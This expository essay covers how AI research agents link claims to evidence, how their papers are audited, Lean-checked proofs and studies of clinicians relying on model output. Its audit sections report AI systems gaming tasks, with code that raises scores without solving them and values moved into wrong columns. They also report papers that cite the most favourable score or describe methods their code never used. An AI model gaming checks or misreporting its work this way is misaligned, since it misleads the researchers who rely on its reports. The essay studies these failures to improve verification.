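### Recording the evidence while the agent works

Some systems write the text first and look for support afterwards. Suppose an agent writes that catalyst A gave a 92% yield without measuring it. A program that adds references later might find "92%" in the log of a run in a different solvent and cite that line, even though it doesn't support the claim. If the agent has to name a log entry before it can write a number, it must find a measurement or leave the number out. It can still name the wrong entry, so the links need checking too.

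*ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system built at Google that records its evidence this way and writes a paper in five steps.

1. A model reads the project's files and writes an outline. Each factual claim has a tag that names its source, such as a line in the experiment log or an entry in the bibliography.
2. A program checks that every tagged source exists and that the reported score is the score of the best run.
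3. A model looks for exaggerated claims, contradictions and missing comparisons, and the system rewrites the outline to fix them. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the outline stops improving.
4. A model turns the outline into a paper, one section at a time.
5. A verifier compares each claim in the draft with its source, because rewording can change what a claim means. The system then rewrites or removes the claims that fail.

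The last step also deletes the tags, so a reader needs the project's files as well as the finished paper to follow the links.

### Following one number from the data to the sentence

In the yield example, the raw data is a balance reading of 1.84 g. A script divides this by the maximum of 2.00 g and writes "run 14, catalyst A, 92.0%" to a log. The report then gives the yield for catalyst A as 92%. To repeat the calculation, a reader needs the original reading, the exact version of the script and its settings.

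The chain can break at any point. The first break in the table comes from a test of the research agent Kosmos, reported in *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025). The others come from Meng and colleagues' audit of papers by other agents.

| Link | In the yield example | A case where it broke |
|---|---|---|
| Data to code | The script reads the mass from run 14 | An agent seems to have mixed up the values for some mice, which made a weak correlation look strong |
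| Code to log | Running the script gives 92.0% | A program scored 26.26 with the settings its agent had tuned, but 22.34 when the auditors reran it with the default ones |
| Log to sentence | The sentence gives the result of run 14 | A paper reported a score of 25.39, but the program submitted with it scored 22.79 |
| Number to meaning | A higher yield is better | A paper treated a cost as a score where higher is better, so the worst result looked like the best |

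The 25.39 was a real result, but the auditors traced it to a side experiment in which the agent had removed one part of its program to see what difference that part made. The model that wrote the paper had received summaries of every stage, and it picked the most favourable score. A search of the project's files would have found 25.39, so the link has to lead to a run of the program that the paper describes.

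A nearly correct number can also come with a false account of how the agent got it. One paper reported a score of 3,311, within about 3% of the auditors' average of 3,214. It attributed the score to a quick approximation used in place of the full simulator, but the code contained no such approximation and ran the full simulator every time.

### Kosmos

Edison Scientific released Kosmos in November 2025. A scientist gives it a dataset and a research question, and it works in cycles for up to 12 hours. In each cycle, its agents carry out up to ten analyses or literature searches, and the system adds summaries of the results to a shared record that it uses to choose the next tasks. An average run executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers. Every statement in the final reports links to a published paper or to a notebook containing code and its output.

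Mitchener and colleagues asked expert scientists whether each of 102 statements from three reports was accurate. The experts couldn't see the linked code or papers, and they analyzed the data or searched the literature themselves. The results therefore measure how often the statements were true, but not how often the links supported them. The counts in the table were calculated from the published percentages.

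| Type of statement | Accurate | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
| Synthesis (interpreting the results) | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |
| All | 79.4% | 81 of 102 |

At the overall error rate, a report with 25 claims would contain about five errors. A run typically produces three or four reports of about this length, which would contain 15 to 20 errors in total, and every incorrect claim would have a link.

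The experts' comments show how a linked statement can be wrong. In the case of the mixed-up mice, Kosmos reported a very strong correlation between two substances. The link leads to the analysis that produced this correlation, and rerunning the code would presumably reproduce it. But an expert who started from the dataset found only a weak correlation that could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.3).

A literature statement can go further than the research supports. Kosmos wrote that the molecule carnosine has specialised roles at the cell membrane. The expert agreed with Kosmos that carnosine binds metals, but pointed out that it dissolves in water and that much of its activity probably occurs away from the membrane.

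In synthesis statements, the mistake may be in the reasoning from a correct result to a conclusion. Polyunsaturated fats made up 31.0% of one type of membrane lipid in the brains of cooled mice, 30.6% in control mice, and 30.0% in mice kept warm. Kosmos concluded that the brain adapts to cold by changing the composition of its membranes, but the expert thought the change might be too small to matter.

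The 57.9% figure for synthesis statements probably overstates how often these conclusions are right. The experts judged only whether each conclusion followed from the results in the report, which they were told to assume were correct. If a conclusion rests on one data analysis, and errors in analysis and interpretation are independent, the analysis and the interpretation are both sound about half the time (0.855 × 0.579 = 0.495). This estimate is rough because there were only 19 synthesis statements.

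A statement may also be accurate but not worth knowing. Rodriques and Hinks (2025) warn in *Kosmos*, the company's announcement of the system, that the system often pursues findings that are statistically significant but scientifically irrelevant, and that longer runs make this more likely.

In *When AI Does Science*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) tested Kosmos independently of its developer. For three of its hypotheses about radiation biology, they checked whether the genes it named did better than genes picked at random.

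- **DNA repair.** Kosmos proposed that the activity of five genes involved in responding to DNA damage predicts how strongly cells react to radiation. About 76% of random five-gene sets had a correlation at least as strong. Nusrat and Nusrat call the hypothesis false, but they had complete data for only four cell lines, too few to settle the question.
- **Two genes in breast cancer cells.** One of the genes, OGT, did no better than many random genes. The other, CDO1, had a correlation of 0.70 with part of the radiation response across 16 cell lines, and only 0.39% of random genes matched it.
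- **Relapse of prostate cancer.** A score based on 12 genes ranked patients by risk better than 98% of random 12-gene scores did. However, 37% of the random scores had an equally large effect on the estimated risk of relapse, so Nusrat and Nusrat consider the result uncertain.

They regard CDO1 as well supported, but they tested it on the same data Kosmos used. About 39 of the 10,000 random genes had a correlation at least as strong as CDO1's. If Kosmos found CDO1 by searching through thousands of genes, we would expect it to find a correlation this strong even if none of them really predicted the response. A test on new cell lines would avoid this problem.

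### Google's Chain-of-Evidence

In *Science One Framework*, a Google blog post from July, Meng and Pfister (2026) set two requirements for a research report. Completeness means that every claim has a recorded evidence chain, and correctness means that each chain supports its claim. If 90 of a report's 100 claims have chains, and 72 of those chains support their claims, the report is 90% complete and 80% of its chains are correct. A report that links every sentence to something, as Kosmos's reports do, can be complete without being correct.

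ScientistOne, which the blog post calls the Science One Framework, is Google's attempt to meet both. It begins with a few papers, follows their citations through a scholarly database, and reads up to 100 papers in full. Several agents then try different solutions in parallel, and a fixed program scores each one. Finally, the system writes the paper in the five steps described above.

The same team designed an audit with four checks.

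1. **Scores.** The auditors rerun the submitted code and compare the result with the score in the paper.
2. **Task violations.** Language models inspect the code for tricks that raise the score without solving the task, such as answers written directly into the program.
3. **References.** A program looks up every reference in scholarly databases.
4. **Method and code.** Language models judge whether the paper describes what the code does.

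Published descriptions of this work give different sample sizes and rates. The figures below are from the version of the paper that covers 75 papers on computer systems problems, 15 from each of five research systems. All five systems used the same language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| System | Score reproduced | Task violations | Invented references | Method matches code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
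| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

Some of the differences come from the test's setup. Meng and colleagues had to adapt the other systems to tasks they weren't built for, and they attribute most of AI Scientist-v2's violations to its poor fit with those tasks. They advise against comparing that system with the others on violations or on the match between method and code.

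ScientistOne's count of zero task violations is also too low. One task asked for a way to arrange a table so that a language model could process it faster. Code from ScientistOne, DeepScientist and AI-Researcher raised the score by moving values into the wrong columns. The audit counted a violation only if at least three of its five judges flagged it. Two flagged DeepScientist's code and one flagged ScientistOne's, so only AI-Researcher's violation counted.

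In the one ScientistOne paper whose text didn't match its code, the text described a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" guided by a language model, but the code used a fixed routing method that never called one. The system's own verifier had missed the discrepancy. The July blog post gives "hybrid neuro-symbolic solvers" as an example of the other systems' errors, but the paper on ScientistOne reports this case as ScientistOne's own error.

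None of the four checks covers a paper's conclusions, and Meng and colleagues draw a mistaken one in their own paper. They state that all the systems matched or beat human experts on all five tasks, but their results table shows that three of the five systems did worse than the experts at reducing the cost of sending data between cloud providers.

For ScientistOne alone, they also checked whether the numbers in its papers matched the log lines named in the tags, and 627 of 639 matched. The check allowed a 5% difference, so a reported yield of 92% would pass even if the log entry was 88%.

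ScientistOne did well in its builders' audit partly because they designed it to prevent the failures the audit measures. For example, it takes references only from a database, and the audit checks whether references appear in databases. The audit is good evidence that these safeguards work on tasks with an automatic score, but it can't show that the papers are good science. No outside group seems to have audited ScientistOne.

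### Claims that nobody can check

A second group tested a similar design, although it also audited its own system. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes XCIENTIST, which links source passages, design changes and experiment records throughout a study. The group compared XCIENTIST with three other systems on three computing problems. For each claim, they checked whether the cited sources supported the idea, the code matched the described design, and the experiments supported the conclusion.

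| | Checks made | Claim contradicted | Not enough evidence to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCIENTIST | 362 | 3 | 26 |
| Three other systems combined | 344 | 14 | 172 |

XCIENTIST's main advantage was that its claims could be checked. Wang and colleagues then had GPT-6 Astra search more widely for evidence on the undecided claims. Of the 172 undecided claims from the other systems, 113 were supported, 34 were contradicted and 25 remained undecided. A missing record is therefore weak evidence that a claim is false, but 34 of the 48 errors found were among the claims that had lacked enough evidence before the wider search.

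These counts are approximate. Each system made different claims, and when people rechecked 20 of the automatic verdicts, they changed six.

### Machine-checked proofs

A machine-checked proof is the strongest kind of evidence chain, because a program checks every step. In Lean, the proof language used for the Riemann Hypothesis, a small program called the kernel confirms that each step follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier results. If the kernel is sound and accepts the proof, the theorem follows from the axioms, even if the model that wrote the proof is unreliable on other tasks.

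In October 2026, OpenAI released a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis together with a Lean proof. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n variables can be set to true or false so that every condition on a list holds. Each condition involves up to three variables. Trying every combination means testing up to 2ⁿ settings. According to the hypothesis, there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps.

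Refuting it requires an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than n. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives the new running time in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from a factor that grows much more slowly, it is

2^(O(n log log n / √(log n))).

The O hides a constant. Dividing the exponent by n leaves that constant times log log n / √(log n), which shrinks to zero, so the running time eventually falls below 2^(cn) for any c. But the ratio shrinks very slowly. With base-2 logarithms, it is 0.66 when n is 2¹⁰⁰ and 0.13 when n is 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, far more variables than any computer could store. The result matters because many other results about hard problems assumed the hypothesis, but the running time alone does not imply a practical speed-up.

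OpenAI's Lean proof gives a slightly weaker bound than its paper does. The weaker bound still refutes the hypothesis, but anyone who quotes the exact running time is relying on the paper's ordinary proof.

People also have to check the formal statement, as they did for the Riemann Hypothesis. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) made this point the day after the announcement. A Lean version of the hypothesis about 3-SAT has to define an algorithm and a step. If "test every combination" counted as one step, a trivial program would solve 3-SAT in one step, and Lean would accept a worthless refutation. OpenAI arranged for three specialists to study its proof, including Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi, who introduced the hypothesis in 1999. Other researchers soon published simpler proofs, so the result doesn't depend on one formal statement.

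A Lean proof can also depend on extra assumptions. *p_ne_np*, an entry in the Lean software catalogue Reservoir, advertises a "machine-verified proof" that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but not quick to find. That proof relies on two added axioms. *Lean 4 Machine-Verified Proof of P = NP* (Arthanari, 2026) advertises a proof of the opposite. They can't both be right, and the question is still open, so a reader has to check the statement and the assumptions behind any "machine-verified" result.

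Some added assumptions are reasonable. In May 2026, an AI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points in a plane. The first Lean version proved only that the disproof follows from a deep theorem in number theory, according to the essay *human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*. Mathematicians already accepted that theorem, but Lean had not checked it.

Listing the main statements and assumptions separately makes them much easier to check. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes a release that lists the Lean statement, the file and the axioms for each of its twelve main results. A reader checking that the formal statements match the mathematics can read twelve statements instead of 249 pages.

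### Why a yield has no such certificate

Lean could certify that 1.84 ÷ 2.00 = 0.92, or that the chemist's script applies the yield formula correctly to any two masses. It could also certify that if the flask held 1.84 g of pure product and the maximum was 2.00 g, the yield was 92%. But it can't certify that the balance was accurate, that the product was dry, or that somebody labelled the flask correctly.

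The Lean version of the Erdős result also depended on an assumption, but mathematicians can remove it by proving the number theory in Lean as well. An assumption about a flask is a claim about the world, so testing it requires more observations.

General claims are even harder to prove. "Catalyst A gives a higher yield than catalyst B" covers reactions that nobody has run, so no set of measurements can guarantee that it is true. A chemist can dry the product and weigh it again, measure its purity, and repeat the reaction with a fresh batch of each catalyst. These checks make an error less likely, but they depend on measurements that could also be wrong.

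## How well researchers can check what models produce

Citations, explanations and confidence scores are useful only if they help readers make better decisions. The best recent tests of this come from medicine, where researchers can compare a clinician's decision with a known diagnosis.

### Citations that look supportive

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of citations in which 46 physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease. After answering each question, they saw the answer from a retrieval system called CORA and the passages it cited. They rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own.

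The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% over the 736 decisions. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The table covers the cases where only the physician or only CORA was right at first.

| | At least one citation looked supportive | No citation looked supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
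| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When physicians thought a citation supported CORA's answer, they accepted more good advice, but they also gave up most of their own right answers when CORA was wrong. But the second row has only 48 decisions. The physicians also rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so some may have rated its sources generously because they already found the answer convincing.

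The physicians' trust in the citations was reasonable on average. Judging by the counts, CORA was right in 87.5% of the decisions, so physicians who accepted every answer without checking would have beaten the 82.6% they achieved by checking. Reading the citations didn't help them enough when the system was wrong and they were right, which is when checking matters most.

### Explanations and confidence scores

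Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 radiologists to four groups. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and a scan. One group had no help, and the other three each saw GPT-4's output in a different format.

| What the radiologists saw | Change in accuracy compared with no help | GPT-4's own accuracy | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
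|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | +5.0 points | 75% | 25–31% |
| A ranked list of five diagnoses, each with a short reason | +2.5 points | 65% (first on the list) | 63–80% |
| A diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 80% | 30% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. The last column gives little support for Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct GPT-4's errors. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as with a bare answer. GPT-4 was also right more often when it wrote out its reasoning, which accounts for some of the gain. The gain remained after a statistical adjustment for this, but it was no longer significant when the researchers compared only the cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format.

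A test with questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission exam, gives better evidence for explanations. The table shows results from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026).

| What people saw | Agreed when the AI was right | Recovered when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| The answer and its probability | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
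| The answer and a language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

These figures imply that the AI was right on 60% of the questions, so people who read the explanations did better than the AI alone. They still left more than half of its mistakes uncorrected. Probabilities seem to have made people more sceptical of both right and wrong answers, which left accuracy about the same.

*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that biased answers from a model held back or worsened physicians' diagnoses of blood diseases, and that showing physicians the model's reasoning did not reduce the harm, though the estimates are very imprecise. Experience doesn't fully protect people either. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions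 they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

### Quick to verify or merely persuasive

These results may reflect what readers can do with an explanation. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of an explanation against the text and find a bad inference in a minute or two. The explanation points the reader to the relevant sentence whether the answer is right or wrong.

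A model might explain that catalyst A gives a higher yield because a bulky group speeds up the slowest step. A chemist can't check this against anything on the page, and testing it might take weeks. The calculation 1.84 ÷ 2.00 = 0.92 is less impressive, but it takes seconds to check. The explanation makes the answer more believable but no easier to check, so if the model writes an equally fluent explanation for a wrong answer, the chemist is worse off than with the answer alone.

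The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to an algorithm more as its output gets harder to corroborate. Persuasive explanations are therefore most dangerous on difficult questions, where researchers most want help. A citation can make a claim easier to check or just more persuasive. If a claim compares two reaction yields, a link to the exact table that lists both makes it quick to verify, while a link to a 40-page article on the reaction mostly makes it look well researched.

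### When checking saves time

Suppose a report makes 100 claims and 20 are wrong, about the error rate experts found for Kosmos. A chemist needs 30 minutes to establish a claim from scratch, or 5 minutes to check it by following a link to the evidence. We'll assume the chemist judges every claim correctly and deletes the wrong ones.

| What the chemist does | Time | Wrong claims left |
|---|---|---|
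| Establishes all 100 from scratch | 50 hours | 0 |
| Checks all 100 through links | 8 hours 20 minutes | 0 |
| Checks ten chosen at random | 50 minutes | about 18 |
| Checks the riskiest ten, of which eight are wrong | 50 minutes | 12 |

If a claim takes 30 minutes to check even with the link, the second row also comes to 50 hours, and tracing saves no time. This can easily happen when the link leads to a long article or to code that the chemist has to understand first.

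Checking the ten riskiest claims turns up an error about every 6 minutes. Checking the other 90 would take another seven and a half hours and turn up an error about every 38 minutes. Even if all ten flagged claims were wrong, ten of the twenty errors would remain. Flagging works better on a more reliable report. If only five claims were wrong and four of them were among the ten riskiest, the chemist would finish checking those ten in 50 minutes with one error left.

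The flags could come from disagreement among repeated answers, a low score from a verifier, or a specialist, since the experts in *SciPredict* could often tell which of their own predictions to trust. A good flag should also reflect how serious an error would be. The chemist should check a claim that has a 5% chance of being wrong and could waste 40 hours of laboratory work before one that has a 40% chance of being wrong and would waste an hour, because the expected loss is 2 hours for the first and 24 minutes for the second. Peer reviewers interviewed for *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026) suggested a similar approach, in which they would check the citations that a paper's argument depends on and leave the minor ones to AI.

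Measured time savings are modest. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial of 50 physicians in which cases took 519 seconds each with a language model and 565 without one, a difference that could be due to chance. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a later trial in which physicians using GPT-4 scored higher on decisions about patient care but took longer.

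Drug-development researchers interviewed for *Making Sense of Animal-to-Human Drug Development Evidence* (2026) said AI had moved their effort from finding papers to checking output. Several found it hard to judge a summary that had no links to the source passages, and one stopped using AI to find literature after it invented too many references. Other researchers may not check. In a survey for *GhostCite* (2026), 23 of 30 peer reviewers said they did not check references thoroughly.

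### Models as error-finders

A second model could do some of this checking, but results in 2025 were discouraging. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* introduced SPOT, a set of 83 published papers with 91 errors serious enough to require a correction or retraction. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors, and only 6.1% of its error reports were correct. Over eight runs, models rarely found the same errors again.

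Models have improved a lot since then. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on 29 of SPOT's errors, all in equations or proofs. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of them (55.2%) when given a single request, and Google's tool, built on the same model, found 26 (89.7%). The tool divides a paper into parts, gives the difficult parts more computation, and has separate agents examine each part. It then merges their reports and checks them with a web search.

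These scores aren't comparable with o3's 21.1%, because Jayaram and colleagues left out other kinds of error, such as duplicated figures, and accepted any logically equivalent description of a mistake. The errors were also public by then, so the models may have seen some of the corrections in training or through the web search.

Planting errors in papers avoids that problem. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers by altering or deleting text. GPT-5.5 caught the most, 71, and the weakest commercial reviewing tool caught 30. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were deletions, one of which removed a paper's statement that it had reported every measure. A model can compare two numbers that disagree, but to notice a deletion it has to know what should have been there. Litvak also cites *Benchmarking Agentic Review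 Systems* (2026), a similar study of papers from eight fields, in which the best set-up found 71.6% of planted errors. A manual audit in that study found only 33 of 40 planted errors clearly valid, so perfect scores may not be possible.

Litvak didn't measure false alarms, though their number could determine whether such a tool is worth using. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments and caught 71 planted errors. The computing cost about 4 cents per error caught, but at 5 minutes per comment, a person would need almost 43 hours to check them all, or 36 minutes per error caught. Pooling every system's output would catch 22 more errors but raise the number of comments to 3,641, although many would be duplicates. Some of the comments that don't match a planted error probably identify real problems that were already in the papers.

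*To Err Is Human* (2025) measures how often the problems reported by another checker are real. The checker reported 316 problems in 60 published AI papers. Researchers examined all of them and confirmed 263 (83.2%). They considered 86 substantive, about one in four of those reported. The checker also found 60% of planted errors.

Results from authors are less favourable. Google offered its tool to people submitting papers to two computer science conferences. More than 90% of survey respondents called the feedback mostly or very helpful, but only 56% at one conference and 65% at the other found it mostly or entirely factual. Authors can dismiss a false criticism of their own proof much faster than an outside reader could, so these tools are probably most useful before a paper is submitted.

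### A literature review with a known answer

Omissions from a literature review are hard to spot unless someone has already listed all the relevant articles. Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) had such a list for *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* Schultz had led a published review of the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern that brings severe storms to western Europe. That review covered 102 articles, of which 18 discussed the plume substantially and 84 mentioned it in passing.

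Five AI tools searched for articles containing the phrase. The best tool found 42, and all five together found 57. The researchers then ran two of the tools, the coding agents Codex and Claude Code, with a university library login. They also gave these two agents and Google's NotebookLM all 102 articles and asked for a database in which each row covered one article and included a quotation with its page number. A script searched the original file for each quotation.

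| | Codex | Claude Code | NotebookLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles found without a library login | 42 | 15 | – |
| Articles found with a library login | 82 | 79 | – |
| Quotations that matched word for word | 100 of 100 | 101 of 101 | 94 of 101 |
| Passing mentions classed as substantial | 66 of 84 | 34 of 84 | 65 of 84 |

Most of what the agents missed was behind a paywall or on a site that blocked them. A researcher who relies on a tool without library access may therefore conclude that the literature has a gap when the tool only lacked a subscription.

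Codex quoted the articles perfectly but still misjudged 79% of the passing mentions of the subject. A script can confirm that a sentence is in an article, but not that the article is about the subject. The quotations were easy to check only because they were in a database. When quotations are in continuous prose, a person has to find each one and look it up, so a researcher who wants a written review should ask for the database too.

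The three tools also wrote reviews, which two experts rated without knowing which tool wrote each one. Both experts gave every tool a higher average for accuracy than for insight. The independent expert's averages were 3.6 to 3.8 out of 5 for accuracy and 2.3 to 2.5 for insight. One review claimed "absolute consensus" where there was none. Another described the plume as moist, an error that also appears in several of the articles, although the air is dry by the original definition. Checking citations would not reveal this error, so a reader would need to know the subject to notice it.

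The prompt may partly explain the low scores for insight, since it had many rules against unsupported statements and did not ask for interpretation. The study covered one topic, with one run per tool, and the two experts gave the same rating only 24% of the time.

### Verifying a result and understanding it

Mathematicians have argued about what remains to be done after a result passes every check. On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, issued a declaration that Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can solve major problems, but they argue that solving problems is a proxy for the real goal of understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a good measure of progress because it required new ideas, which other mathematicians then discussed, simplified and eventually put into textbooks.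 If companies produce solutions faster than people can absorb them, the number of solved problems no longer measures how much people understand.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disagrees in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He points out that mathematicians already rely on theorems they have not fully understood, and that some human proofs run to thousands of pages that no one person can absorb. He sees a formally verified proof as a new tool that people can use at once, then decide later which parts are worth understanding.

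In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, the Fields medallist Gowers (2026) takes a position between the two. Some mathematicians mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that, while others mainly want to understand and solve problems to get there. Gowers thinks mathematics has benefited from having both.

Much depends on whether researchers can come to understand a result once they know it is true. After OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, they did so by finding simpler refutations within days. The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis will be harder to understand because it is 17 million lines long.

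Nguyen's argument is stronger for mathematics than for laboratory science. A theorem includes the conditions under which it holds, so anyone can apply it safely when those conditions are met, even without knowing why it is true. A measured yield doesn't come with a list of the conditions under which it will hold. A chemist who has confirmed ten times that catalyst A gives a 92% yield can keep using it for that reaction, but without knowing why it works, has little basis for choosing a catalyst for a different reaction.
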